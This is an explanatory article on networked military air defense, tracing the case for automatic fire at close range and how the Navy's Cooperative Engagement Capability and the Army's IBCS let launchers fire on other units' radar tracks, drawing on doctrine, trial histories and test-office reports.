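# Networked Air Defense and Automatic Fire: From Defending One Ship to Defending a Theater

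## Air defense and the case for automatic fire at close range

Air defense means finding aircraft, missiles and other flying weapons and destroying them before they reach their targets. Armed forces have automated more and more of it since the Second World War, and for some decades they have had weapons that can fire at an incoming missile without a human ordering that particular shot. In 2022, Gregory Allen, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, counted missile defense among the autonomous weapons "already in widespread and broadly accepted use" (*DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*). The reasons for accepting such weapons developed from the defense of a single ship or base under attack. They do not obviously apply to the regional networks in which air defenses now increasingly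 operate.

In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, traces the push to automate first to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and then to fear of atomic attack on the United States. One early result he describes was SAGE, a computer system that directed the air defense of North America from the late 1950s. SAGE took reports from radars around the edge of the continental United States, worked out the path of each aircraft and showed operators which defenses were within range, and people then ordered the shot. In 1956, the Navy began a smaller version for groups of warships.

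### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is one attempt to destroy one target, and it follows much the same steps whatever the weapon. Soldiers call these steps a "detect-to-engage" sequence or a "kill chain". *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US Navy specification for ships' combat system manuals, lists detection, tracking, identification, threat evaluation, the pairing of threats with weapons, engagement, and assessment of the result.

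A radar sends out a pulse and detects the echo, which may come from a missile, a flock of birds or the crest of a wave. The next step turns echoes into a track, a computed and continuously updated record of one object's position, speed and identity. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff manual *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) distinguishes detections from tracks. A sensor supplies detections, and a machine process or a human operator must evaluate them before a track exists. Everyone further along the chain works from the track and seldom from the object itself. If the computer builds a track out of interference, the later steps can all go smoothly and still end in a shot at nothing or at the wrong object.

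Identification attaches a label to the track, such as friend, hostile or unknown. Positive evidence concerns the object itself, such as a pilot's sighting or the object's reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. IFF is a coded radio exchange that can confirm a friend but cannot prove an enemy. Other evidence is procedural, such as whether the object keeps to a route and height that commanders have set aside for friendly aircraft. The Joint Chiefs tell units to use every opportunity "within tactical timelines" to resolve doubts about a track before they fire, but a missile seconds away can leave little time to do so.

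Two decisions follow. Someone with engagement authority, the delegated right to order that a target be fired on, decides whether to shoot. A person or an automated system also decides which weapon takes which target, a choice known as weapon-target assignment. After the shot, the defenders assess whether they have destroyed the target. When there is enough time to check the result between shots, the Joint Chiefs favor shoot-look-shoot, in which the defenders fire again only if the target is still coming. This saves interceptors, the missiles that a defender fires at incoming weapons.

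The equipment divides roughly along the same lines. A sensor, usually a radar, finds and tracks objects. Some sensors, such as the radar aircraft known as AWACS, mainly watch a wide area, while others also produce data of fire-control quality, which is accurate and fresh enough to guide an interceptor. A launcher holds interceptors and releases them on an electronic order, but it normally doesn't track objects itself. At the command post, computers and people combine the tracks, label them, make decisions and assign the weapons. A warship carries all of this equipment, and a few weapons combine it on a single mount.

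### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic

*MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* distinguishes three operating modes for a ship's air defense. In manual mode, people read the display, judge what the object is, pick a weapon and fire it. In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks the target and proposes an engagement, then waits for approval. In automatic mode, the computer goes on to fire unless somebody stops it. A Navy training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, describes the Ship Self-Defense System, which either recommends an engagement on a display or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons, jams the attacker, launches decoys, or combines these responses.

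*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre 2016) uses different terms for the same distinction. A human is "in the loop" if the machine stops for approval after each task, and "on the loop" if it carries on unless a supervisor intervenes. The human is "out of the loop" if nobody can intervene in time. Automatic air defense normally has a human on the loop, which makes it what US policy calls an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system.

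Phalanx is the simplest case. It is a radar-guided 20-millimeter gun that serves as a warship's inner layer of defense, and the Navy first installed it in 1980, on the carrier USS *Coral Sea*. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* lists the functions the single mount performs automatically, from search and threat evaluation to kill assessment and ceasing fire, and notes that separate systems usually perform them. The current version can also fire at small boats, helicopters and drones, but an operator stays in the loop for those targets. The gun's mode therefore depends on how fast and how ambiguous the target is. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft from a magazine of 1,550, enough for about 21 seconds of continuous fire.

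Aegis, a far larger system than Phalanx, ties the radars, computers and weapons of a cruiser or destroyer, including Phalanx itself, into one combat system, according to *Aegis Modernization Program* by DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office. Its main radar can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). Crews control the automation through "doctrine statements", rules that set in advance what the computer will do with any target that meets certain conditions. People exercise judgment when they write a rule and switch it on, which may be well before a target appears.

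Patriot, the US Army's ground-based missile system, does not fire in semi-automatic mode until an operator authorizes the engagement. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it, though the crew can still abort the missile in flight. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, recalls in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a short-lived system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Army initially told crews not to use automatic mode, but they switched to it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to take part in each step. A Patriot field manual (U.S. Army, 2016), a reposting of an older text, shows that identification has its own automatic or manual setting, separate from the one for engagement. Automating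 identification is therefore a separate choice from automating engagement, and each needs its own justification.

### Defending a point and defending an area

Point defense protects one ship, vehicle or site against weapons coming at it. Area defense protects other units or places within range of the defending weapon, and theater defense does the same across a whole region of war. US doctrine differs slightly. The Joint Chiefs define point defense as protecting "limited areas", and their examples include a missile unit that guards an airfield or a carrier strike group, which is a formation of ships. They use a separate term, self-defense, for a unit that protects itself with its own weapons. The Joint Chiefs reissued their manual in April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*, but these definitions reappear almost unchanged in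 the Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025).

The Air Force advisory also warns that permission to fire in self-defense "may or may not extend to defense of others", depending on the instructions for each operation. A destroyer may use the same radar and the same interceptor against a missile heading for its own hull and one heading for a tanker ten miles away, but permission to fire at the first does not necessarily cover the second.

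The case for automatic fire depends on its purpose and on the space in which it is used. That space is the local engagement envelope, the area around one defended platform or site in which its own sensors and weapons can detect and destroy an attacker. A ship's envelope moves with the ship. The official counterpart for air bases is the base defense zone. Commanders draw this zone no wider than the reach of the base's short-range defensive weapons, and they set entry, exit and IFF procedures so that friendly pilots know how to avoid being mistaken for intruders.

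Area defense has no such natural boundary. It combines fighters, long-range missiles, and sensors on the ground and in the air, and the places it defends may be far from any of them.

### Four premises

Writers who accept automatic fire in point defense seldom lay out their reasons as an argument. Put together, the reasons come to four premises:

1. There is no time for a human decision.
2. Whatever is flying at the ship is recognizably an attack.
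3. A mistake can harm only what is nearby.
4. An operator on the spot watches and can switch the system off.

People may have too little time to respond because one missile is too fast or because too many arrive at once. *Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting*, by the American research organization CNA, describes threats too numerous, fast or changeable for people to control the response. Hawley, who is otherwise wary of automation, accepts this point for ballistic missiles, and so do some people who want tighter rules. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a minimum time for human decisions because an operator without at least a few seconds merely rubber-stamps the decision, but it exempts time-critical defensive systems. However, an Aegis doctrine statement is also a human decision, so the shortage of time rules out only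 a person's judgment about a particular object.

The case for automatic fire at close range depends on attacks being recognizable. Few harmless objects approach a warship at missile speed, and a base defense zone sets rules for friendly aircraft so that others stand out. But even at short range, an attack is harder to recognize beside a busy runway than on an empty sea. Hawley contrasts Safeguard with Patriot, which works at lower altitudes in a cluttered and ambiguous sky, where a track is considerably more likely to be mislabeled. He calls Patriot's automatic logic "brittle", meaning it cannot reliably handle unusual or unclear situations. Work, who is much more favorable to autonomous weapons than Hawley, similarly concedes that a quick return to human control matters most when friendly aircraft are flying in the defended airspace.

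Scharre measures the harm a mistake can do by a system's damage potential, which is the damage it could cause before a person corrects it. This depends on how hazardous the task is in its surroundings and how long correction takes. CNA uses similar reasoning when it rates the collateral risk of "maritime local defense" as relatively low, giving the example of a ship at sea defending itself against missiles and torpedoes. A Phalanx that goes wrong has a short range and only 21 seconds of ammunition, but a friendly ship or helicopter could still be within that range.

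The Pentagon has treated weapons that cover a larger area as riskier. Work describes LOCAAS, a small attack weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers and destroy any that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but defense leaders never fielded it because they judged the danger of unintended engagements too high, especially if the search grew wider or longer. LOCAAS was built to attack, so it is only loosely comparable to air defense, but the concern about area applies to both.

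The operator on the spot is meant to correct mistakes quickly. Scharre identifies two sources of delay: communications, and the time a person needs to recognize a problem and decide what to do. Aboard a single ship the communications delay nearly disappears, since the supervisor sits a few decks from the gun, but the person still needs time to think. If there is no time for a human decision, as the case for automatic fire claims, an operator will rarely be able to veto a shot in time either. A Patriot crew may manage to abort a missile in flight, but nobody can call back a burst from a gun. Realistically, the operator can keep the automatic mode off while friendly aircraft are close, and stop a first mistake from being repeated.

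Lack of time is the reason to automate at all, but by itself it would justify automatic fire anywhere that missiles are fast. The other three premises make automatic fire tolerable. A recognizable attack makes error less likely, while short reach and a watchful operator limit the harm an error can do. Safeguard illustrates the risk of relying on speed alone. Hawley thinks near-autonomous operation was a reasonable choice there, but his reason is that the system existed for nuclear war, when tolerance for risk is very high. That reason rarely applies to ordinary air defense.

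The case for automatic fire is also stronger because the targets are mostly munitions rather than people, although Phalanx engages aircraft too, some of which have crews.

In the standard example, a single ship detects the missile with its own radar, fires at it with its own gun, and is also the missile's target, while its crew watches the screen. In a network, different units can fill these roles, because they can now share radar data well enough for one to fire at a target that only another has detected. Which of the four premises still hold when the radar, the launcher and the defended place belong to different units?

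## How ships share radar data and fire on another ship's track

The Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) is a US Navy network that lets ships and aircraft share radar data quickly and accurately enough to guide a missile. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a long-standing technical adviser to the Navy, conceived the system in the 1970s and 1980s. By 2018, more than 140 ships, aircraft and mobile Marine Corps units had it, according to a preface added that year to Bath (2002).

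Ships need one another's data largely because radar beams travel in nearly straight lines while the sea's surface curves. The greatest distance at which a radar can detect a target, in kilometers, is approximately 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the target in meters. A ship with a radar 15 meters above the water therefore cannot detect a missile flying at 5 meters until it is about 25 kilometers away. At 300 meters per second, a little under the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in 84 seconds. For a radar aircraft at 7,500 meters, the same formula gives about 366 kilometers, or some 20 minutes of flight. Garcia (2018), in *Cooperative Engagement Capability*, a Navy briefing, draws the same contrast between ship and aircraft and calls for an "elevated sensor" in the network. The shortage of time that justifies automatic fire on a lone ship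 thus depends partly on where the radar is.

Near coasts, ships face problems besides height. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), APL's own account of the system, describes mountains that block the radar beam, echoes from land that hide targets, and airliners that share the sky with warplanes. Jamming may also hide a target from one ship but not from another that views it from a different direction.

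### Sending measurements instead of finished tracks

Warships exchanged tracks long before CEC, and they still do, over tactical data links such as Link 11 and Link 16. On these radio networks, each unit reports tracks it has already computed. The receiving ship gets the other ship's estimate of the target's position, but not the radar measurements behind it.

A ship that receives only a finished track must accept the way the sender computed it, and no single method suits every purpose. *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (Bath, 2020) explains the trade-off in the tracking filter, the algorithm that turns a series of measurements into a position and speed. A filter that gives each new measurement little weight smooths out noise and predicts well far ahead, which helps to choose an intercept point, but it lags when the target turns. A filter that gives new measurements more weight follows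 the turn but produces a noisier track. Most combat systems therefore filter the same measurements differently for different jobs.

CEC sends the measurements themselves. When a ship's radar gets an echo from a target, the ship passes on the target's range, bearing and elevation. It also passes on replies to IFF signals and, if available, the Doppler reading, which gives the target's speed toward or away from the radar.

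The Data Distribution System, CEC's radio network, carries all this. Data from a ship 30 or 40 miles away must reach the weapon computer about as quickly as data from a radar a few feet away. In the version APL described in 1995, each ship had a cylindrical antenna with about 1,000 elements that formed a narrow, steerable beam. Two ships pointed their beams at each other, exchanged a burst of data lasting some thousandths of a second, and moved on to other partners. Each unit independently calculated the same exchange timetable and used an atomic clock to stay synchronized. If a link between two ships failed, all the units revised their timetables identically and routed data around it.

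A computer on each unit, the Cooperative Engagement Processor, then combines the data. It aligns measurements from other ships with its own ship's coordinates, a step called gridlock, and works out which measurements belong to the same object. It combines those measurements, taken by several sensors on different units, into a single composite track, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. Each unit runs the same calculation on the same data, without a central computer, so all of them should arrive at the same tracks with the same track numbers. If a ship's own radar loses the target for a while, measurements from other ships keep the track going. Without them, the ship would have to extrapolate the track and might not find the target again.

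### What two radars can do together

A simple case shows the gain in accuracy. Suppose two radars are each 50 kilometers from a target, one due west of it and the other due south. Each has a typical error of 30 meters in range and 0.2 degrees in bearing, which amounts to about 175 meters sideways at that distance. The western radar therefore fixes the target's east–west position to within about 30 meters but its north–south position only to within about 175 meters. For the southern radar, the reverse is true.

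The standard way to combine independent estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its typical error. On either axis, the error of the combined estimate is

σ = 1 / √(1/30² + 1/175²) ≈ 29.6 meters.

The western radar gets about 97 percent of the weight on the east–west axis. If the two radars disagree by 200 meters there, the combined position lies only about 6 meters from the western radar's estimate. The southern radar dominates the north–south axis in the same way, so the composite track is accurate to about 30 meters in both directions. Most of the benefit comes from the angle between the two radars' lines of sight, since two of these radars side by side would have an error of about 21 meters in range but 124 meters sideways.

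This arithmetic holds only if the errors are random and independent, and errors from misalignment between ships are neither. Suppose the southern ship's navigation system places the ship 100 meters too far north. Its measurements then place the target 100 meters too far north, and because they carry 97 percent of the weight on that axis, the composite position shifts by 97 meters. The formula would still give an error of 30 meters. Gridlock finds and removes such offsets by comparing local and remote measurements. The ships' clocks must also agree closely, because a missile moving at 300 meters per second travels 30 meters in a tenth of a second. According to *The Cooperative Engagement Capability*, the clocks across the network agreed to within microseconds.

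Sharing radar data also spreads errors. APL's engineers found that a rate of false tracks one ship can tolerate is often too high for a network, where every unit receives the others' false tracks as well as its own. They added processing to screen out false tracks.

The U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Systems Fleet Sensor Netting Debate Intensifies* describes a rival to CEC from Solipsys, a network that sent each user only the data they needed. Its supporters said it used less radio capacity than CEC. Raytheon, CEC's prime contractor, replied that it had introduced the same feature.

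In practice, ships hold nearly the same picture. A ship still has to reconcile its CEC data with tracks from the older data links. Bath notes that these sources report accuracy differently and sometimes incompletely, and that their data may arrive late or with gaps. Simulations cited in *Sensor Netting with Integrated Fire Control* (Grant, 2002) showed that major air defense sensors outside the shared network make the picture on the data links less clear and consistent.

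### Three degrees of dependence

A ship can make limited use of another unit's data or depend on it entirely for a shot. *Future Integrated Fire Control* (Young, 2005) categorizes these options. The paper, by an engineer at the defense company Northrop Grumman, proposes a future design, but its categories also fit what CEC does.

Precision cueing makes the firing ship least dependent on other units. Another unit's data tells the ship where to point its own radar, and the ship fires only once that radar is tracking the target. A radar normally needs strong or repeated echoes before it starts a track, because noise would otherwise create many false tracks. When the target's position is already known, the ship can relax that requirement and concentrate on a small patch of sky. According to *The Cooperative Engagement Capability*, a radar with an electronically steered beam may then need only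 one look, and a rotating radar only one sweep instead of several. The ship therefore acquires the target farther away.

In launch on remote, a ship fires an interceptor using another unit's data, and its own radar takes over the guidance later. This lets the ship fire earlier, while the target is still outside its radar coverage. If its radar doesn't pick up the target in time, the interceptor may be wasted.

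Engage on remote means the ship carries out the whole engagement using another unit's data, without its own radar ever tracking the target. Young uses the term more loosely, to include engagements in which remote sensors support only part of the process. With the Standard Missile-2 (SM-2), which the Navy used in the early CEC trials, the ship sends the missile steering updates during the middle of its flight. Near the end, the ship illuminates the target with a separate radar beam, and the missile homes on the reflection. In an engage-on-remote shot, the ship uses another unit's data both to calculate the updates and to point the beam.

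This arrangement can overcome jamming, because the ship can illuminate a target that it cannot detect. The target must still be above the ship's horizon, because the illuminating beam, like the radar's search beam, travels in a straight line. Shooting beyond the horizon requires either a higher illuminator or a missile that doesn't need one.

Young describes two further arrangements, forward pass and remote fire. In a forward pass, one unit launches the missile and another takes control of it in flight. In remote fire, a unit other than the one launching the missile decides to launch it.

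| Arrangement | Data for the launch | Support after launch | Who decides to launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision cueing | Firing unit's own radar, after a cue | Firing unit | Firing unit |
| Launch on remote | Another unit | Firing unit's own radar | Firing unit |
| Engage on remote | Another unit | Another unit's data throughout | Firing unit |
| Forward pass | Either | Another unit takes control | Firing unit |
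| Remote fire | Another unit | Either unit may have control | Another unit |

Bath points out that most weapons need extra radar effort, such as more frequent updates, before a track reaches fire-control quality. A radar that does this for another ship's shot has less time for its own search. CEC therefore sends data of that quality to the firing ship only "when desired", as Alexander (2018) puts it in *Cooperative Engagement Capability*, another Navy briefing.

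### The sea trials

CEC grew out of an earlier APL program to coordinate the air defenses of a group of ships. According to *History of BGAAWC/FACT* (2002), that program was meant to share Aegis ships' tracks with the rest of the group, including ships with the older Terrier and Tartar missile systems. APL took a CEC prototype to sea for the first important experiment in 1990, and the Navy made CEC a formal acquisition program in 1992.

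The main trials came in 1994, when the Navy dedicated an entire carrier battle group to testing for the first time. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* lists five ships: the carrier *Dwight D. Eisenhower*, the Aegis cruisers *Anzio* and *Cape St. George*, the destroyer *Kidd* and the amphibious ship *Wasp*. A US Customs Service aircraft relayed data between them. The ships had four types of combat system, so the trials tested whether CEC could connect different systems.

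Early in the year, the group worked off Virginia, where East Coast air traffic was dense and military flying was heavy. The testers wanted to know whether each ship would independently build the same picture, even when the testers jammed the radars. APL reported that the pictures were identical and that the ships kept track of targets behind the jamming because some ships viewed those targets from other directions.

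In June the ships moved to a range near Puerto Rico to fire missiles. Drones flew east, turned back toward the ships and, in most runs, dropped to just above the waves. In some runs, aircraft jammed the ships' radars to screen the drones. The testers tried two kinds of shot. In the first, data from other ships cued the defending ship's radar, and the ship fired a short-range Sea Sparrow missile in self-defense. In the second, a ship fired an SM-2 using only remote data.

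The first engage-on-remote shot was easy by design. The drone flew high, and the Navy's testers kept the firing Aegis cruiser from reporting its own radar data so that it would have to use another cruiser's. Later runs were much harder, and in some of them jamming might have kept the firing ship from ever detecting the drone. APL reports that the missiles came close enough to destroy their targets "in almost all cases", but it does not give the number of shots or misses, and it was reporting on its own invention. Still, the trials showed that the method worked with real missiles against low, screened targets, at least on a range where the testers knew what every drone was.

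Immediately afterwards, the group took part in an exercise with Army and Air Force units and tracked a test ballistic missile. *Anzio* detected it just after launch, and the other ships used *Anzio*'s data to pick it up on their own radars within seconds. The ships held one composite track until the missile hit the sea.

The battle group then took the equipment to the Mediterranean from October 1994 to March 1995, although the Navy had cleared it only for testing and the ships had to turn it off for normal operations. The shipboard equipment weighed about 9,000 pounds. The Navy's carrier-based radar aircraft, the E-2C Hawkeye, could carry no more than 550 pounds, so an airborne version was not possible until the electronics became smaller.

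The Navy fielded CEC in 1998, according to *Detection Systems Information Fusion* (2005), and formally evaluated it in 2001. In one stress test that February, 11 units ran a network for four hours with 800 to 1,000 tracks across 700 by 800 nautical miles. The Navy's operational test command found the ship version effective and suitable for service. Grant, who managed the program at APL, calls such unconditional acceptance unusual for a system this large. Full-rate production of the ship version began in 2002, according to the Department of Defense's *CEC MSAR, December 31, 2023* (2023).

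### Firing beyond the horizon

In January and February 1996, the Navy tested a way to engage targets beyond a ship's horizon in a demonstration in Hawaii called Mountain Top. The testers put radars and an illuminator on a mountain on Kauai to stand in for an aircraft, and CEC linked them to an Aegis cruiser at sea. The cruiser fired SM-2 missiles at low-flying drones beyond its own horizon, and the mountaintop station illuminated the drones during the missiles' final approach. Zinger and Krill report in *Mountain Top* that the demonstration succeeded, and they call it a new type of cooperative engagement, the forward pass. The Army ran its own 22-day part of the experiment, which confirmed the "potential" to engage cruise missiles beyond the line of sight of ground-based radars, according to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*.

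Naval Integrated Fire Control-Counter Air (NIFC-CA) made this a regular capability. In a typical engagement, an E-2D Advanced Hawkeye, the successor to the E-2C, finds the target from the air. CEC carries the data to an Aegis ship, which fires a Standard Missile-6 (SM-6). The SM-6 has its own radar seeker, so the target doesn't have to be illuminated in the last seconds, as it was from the mountain. The ship can then use much more of the missile's range against low targets, over land as well as sea. The Navy has since tried the same arrangement against ship targets.

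An earlier first shot also leaves room for later ones. Bath gives a simplified formula for the chance of destroying every missile in a raid:

P = [1 − (1 − p)ᴸ]ᴺ,

where p is the chance that one layer of defense destroys a given missile, L is the number of layers and N is the number of missiles. With five missiles and a 70 percent chance per layer, a single layer destroys them all only about 17 percent of the time. Two layers raise that to 62 percent, and three to 87 percent. A long-range shot on an aircraft's data can add a layer outside those that the ship already has.

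The formula assumes that the layers fail independently, which Bath says is more plausible when they use different technologies. But if the long-range and short-range missiles both rely on the same composite track, and that track is misplaced or mislabeled, the one error can make both layers fail. The layers regain some independence when the ship's own radar is tracking the target before the later shots.

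### What the Pentagon's test office has found

The 2001 evaluation covered an early version of CEC. The Navy has since changed both CEC and the combat systems used with it, and the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, has not been able to reach a conclusion about the newer combinations. Its reports for three consecutive fiscal years describe tests that went wrong or did not happen.

In July 2023 the Navy began testing CEC with a newer version of Aegis. The fiscal 2023 edition of DOT&E's *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)* judged the test inadequate because problems with the availability of the SM-6 and the reliability of the E-2D prevented several planned events. NIFC-CA relies on the same missile and aircraft. The Navy completed some of the tracking and missile-firing events and planned to finish the rest in fiscal 2024.

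The next year's edition of DOT&E's *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)* reported that the Navy had conducted no operational test of CEC on Aegis ships that year. In a December 2023 test on a *Zumwalt*-class destroyer, another CEC unit that was supposed to take part had an equipment failure, so the testers could not evaluate how well the system distributed data, which was one of their main aims.

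The Navy returned to Aegis ships in March 2025, when the cruiser *Chosin* ran tracking exercises, some with the destroyer *Mustin* on a CEC network. According to DOT&E, the exercises "revealed performance issues of both Aegis and CEC", which the office does not describe publicly. Mechanical and electrical trouble aboard *Chosin* cut the test short. A Navy article from that August, Kunstmann's *Cooperative Engagement Capability* (2025), nevertheless credits CEC with "flawless coordination".

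DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026) concludes that there is still too little data to judge the effectiveness or suitability of the current version of CEC on Aegis ships, *Zumwalt*-class destroyers or *Gerald R. Ford*-class carriers. Planned tests on the *Ford* did not go ahead because of maintenance and competing demands on the ship. The Navy now expects to finish testing on all three types of ship in fiscal 2028. Testers also lack enough data to judge how well CEC on Aegis ships would withstand a cyberattack. The Navy is also developing a successor, CEC Block II, and plans to begin its operational tests in fiscal 2027, before it expects to finish testing the current version.

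The trials of the 1990s and 2001 are good evidence that ships can fuse measurements and fire on them. The public test record has "insufficient data" to establish how reliably today's Aegis ships do so in realistic conditions, though this does not mean that the system fails. Anyone who wants to automate remote engagements would need evidence of that reliability.

### Where a person still gives the order

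CEC automates most of the steps before a shot. Without any action by the crew, it shares measurements, builds the composite tracks and cues radars toward targets that meet a ship's criteria. It needs no extra operator aboard. The crew of one ship, the net control unit, starts the network from a menu.

That crew can also set the rules by which every ship in the network labels tracks, based on IFF replies, speed, and position relative to borders and air routes. In one of the 1994 firings, the rules marked most tracks as "unknown assumed friendly", while the intended firing ship used the composite data and the rules to label the drone "unknown assumed enemy". Grant acknowledges that even when CEC locates an aircraft precisely, its hostile identity may only be assumed, because it is not a known friend and is behaving suspiciously. Adding radars improves the position estimate far more than it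 improves that inference.

The firing ship gives the order to engage. In the first engage-on-remote shot, the firing cruiser ordered the engagement, and the other cruiser's radar immediately began updating the track more often to support it. The net control unit can also switch on rules that recommend which ship should take which target, but these rules do not order a ship to fire.

Young wants to preserve this arrangement even in a much more automated network. Waiting for a distant headquarters could take too long, and commanders of individual ships have traditionally controlled their own weapons and sensors. Under Young's proposal, every unit would run the same decision software and get the same recommendation for the best shooter. Operators could always override the software's assignments for their own unit's equipment, and in many cases they would have to approve a launch. The proposal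 also includes a fully automatic mode, in which operators could only veto the software's decisions.

Even when the order to fire comes from the firing ship, a person may not give it for each shot. An Aegis ship can run in automatic mode, and CEC supplies remote data in a form that the ship's combat system can use as if it were local. In principle, a ship using a doctrine statement to fire on any track that meets certain conditions could therefore fire on one that its own radar has never held, unless the crew writes the rule to exclude such tracks. APL describes remote engagement as "essentially transparent" to operators, meaning that they work much as they would with their own radar. They can call up a display that lists which sensors contribute to a track, but somebody has to look at it, and in a remote engagement the ship has no radar contact of its own to check the display against.

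## How the Army's IBCS connects radars and launchers

The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) lets a land-based launcher fire without a radar of its own, whereas a ship that fires on another ship's track still has its own radar, even if that radar never finds the target. IBCS is a network of command posts, radio relays and software made by the defense company Northrop Grumman. The Army awarded the main development contract in 2009 and intends IBCS to replace the separate command posts that came with each of its air defense weapons.

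### Why a Patriot battery was a closed set

The Army designed Patriot in the 1970s and fielded it in the 1980s. A Patriot battery, the basic firing unit, has a radar, a command post called the Engagement Control Station, and several launchers. The designers built these parts to work with one another and little else.

William Lamb, a Northrop Grumman manager and former Army air defense officer, describes the drawbacks in TWZ's *How The Army Will Use Its Super Integrated Air Defense System*. A battery that loses its control station is out of action, even if its radar and launchers still work. The radar also transmits steering commands to the PAC-3, one of Patriot's interceptors, so the launchers must be near it, which limits how much of the missile's range the battery can use.

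A closed battery can also engage only what its own radar detects. With IBCS, it can fire using data from another unit's radar, which in some cases lets it defend a larger area, according to *Integrated Air and Missile Defense Battle Command System (IBCS)*, a reference page by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Two batteries on the same network are less likely to waste interceptors by firing at the same target.

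IBCS removes the battery's control station and connects the radar and launchers separately to a shared network. A commander can then send only the radars and launchers a task requires instead of a complete Patriot battalion.

### Command posts, relays and interfaces

The new command post is the Engagement Operations Center (EOC), a shelter on a five-ton truck with its own antenna mast and two operator workstations. Soldiers can set up a tent beside it with up to ten more workstations, and they can fight from the shelter while the tent is going up. Batteries and battalions use the same type of EOC.

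The Integrated Fire Control Network carries data between the EOCs, radars and launchers. Lamb says the Army plans to give each battalion six EOCs and 12 mobile relays. Each relay has a 30-meter mast, radios and a computer, and extends the network to equipment too far away to connect directly.

Older equipment also needs an adapter. DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, named for the program that includes IBCS, describes hardware interface kits that connect Patriot and Sentinel components to the network through either a relay or an EOC. The Sentinel is a rotating radar that the Army has long used to watch for low-flying aircraft and missiles. Williams, technical director of the Army office that manages IBCS, writes in *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires* (2026) that the government owns the documents that define the interfaces, which makes it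 easier to connect equipment from other services and allies.

Every EOC on the network has the same air picture, so if an attack destroys one, the others can continue the battle. The network reroutes data automatically when part of it fails. A company spokesperson told Naval Technology that the software sends the most important data first when the network is congested. Soldiers can link distant sites by fiber-optic cable or satellite, and Northrop Grumman has displayed IBCS data in command centers thousands of miles away.

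IBCS can receive data from some systems that it does not control. It has exchanged data with F-35 fighters, and a bridge that the Army developed with the Missile Defense Agency can pass tracks between IBCS and the Navy's CEC. But the Army generals in charge of the effort told Breaking Defense that they did not expect other services to let IBCS control their equipment, and thought that was probably wise. Even within the Army, the system that directs short-range defense against small drones was still separate from IBCS when Lamb spoke in 2024. *US Army to test missile defense command system with THAAD weapon* (Judson, 2024) reported that the Army planned experiments that year to pass IBCS data to THAAD, its high-altitude missile defense system.

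### From a distant Sentinel to the intercept

In November 2023, at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, the Army used IBCS to shoot down a cruise missile target with a PAC-3 interceptor and no Patriot radar on the network. According to Lamb, the software used data from three Sentinel radars, which were never designed to work with Patriot, to calculate how to aim and guide the interceptor.

This arrangement can give defenders more warning. Suppose, with the same equipment, that a PAC-3 launcher protects an airfield and one of the Sentinels stands 40 kilometers away, toward the threat. A cruise missile approaches at 250 meters per second, 50 meters above flat ground. For an antenna 5 meters high, the horizon formula used earlier for ships gives a detection distance of about 38 kilometers, so a radar at the airfield would detect the missile about two and a half minutes before it arrived.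 The forward Sentinel could detect it about 78 kilometers from the airfield, a little over five minutes before it arrived.

The Sentinel starts a track, and its interface kit sends the data through a relay to the EOCs. The software there checks whether the other Sentinels are reporting the same object and, if so, combines their data into a composite track. It also classifies the object, compares the available weapons and recommends one, in this case the PAC-3 at the airfield.

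An operator in an EOC, who may be far from the airfield, sees the recommendation and orders the engagement. The order travels over the network to the launcher, which fires. While the interceptor is in flight, the Sentinels keep tracking the target and the software revises the intercept point. A separate antenna called Remote Interceptor Guidance-360 (RIG-360) sends the corrections to the PAC-3. The Army developed RIG-360 so that launchers would no longer have to stay near a Patriot radar. Near the target, the interceptor's own radar seeker takes over. Afterwards, the crew checks whether the Sentinels are still tracking anything.

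This is an engage-on-remote shot, like those in the Navy's trials, but the soldiers at the launcher have no local radar to check the track against. The other Sentinels can provide a check if they also detect the missile. If only the forward Sentinel detects it, the engagement depends on that radar and its relay.

### What the software does and what the operator approves

The software fuses the tracks, classifies targets, matches them with weapons and reroutes data without waiting for a person. Williams says it compares the options to save the most advanced interceptors for the most demanding targets. Before a battle, another program, the Integrated Defense Designer, recommends where to put equipment to cover the area well.

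Ordinarily, soldiers then decide whether to fire. DOT&E says they use the EOC to "monitor and direct" the use of sensors and the engagement of threats. In a 2020 flight test, IBCS tracked the targets and sent engagement options to the air defenders, according to Defense News' *Army missile defense battle command system takes out cruise missile threats*.

At an arms fair in February 2025, a Northrop Grumman spokesperson said IBCS also has an automatic mode, in which the operator is "on top of the loop" and the system "is going to launch on its own, unless you deny it". Under US policy, this would make IBCS an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, like Patriot in its automatic mode. The spokesperson called it "almost a semi autonomous mode", but the policy defines semi-autonomous weapons as those that engage only targets an operator has selected.

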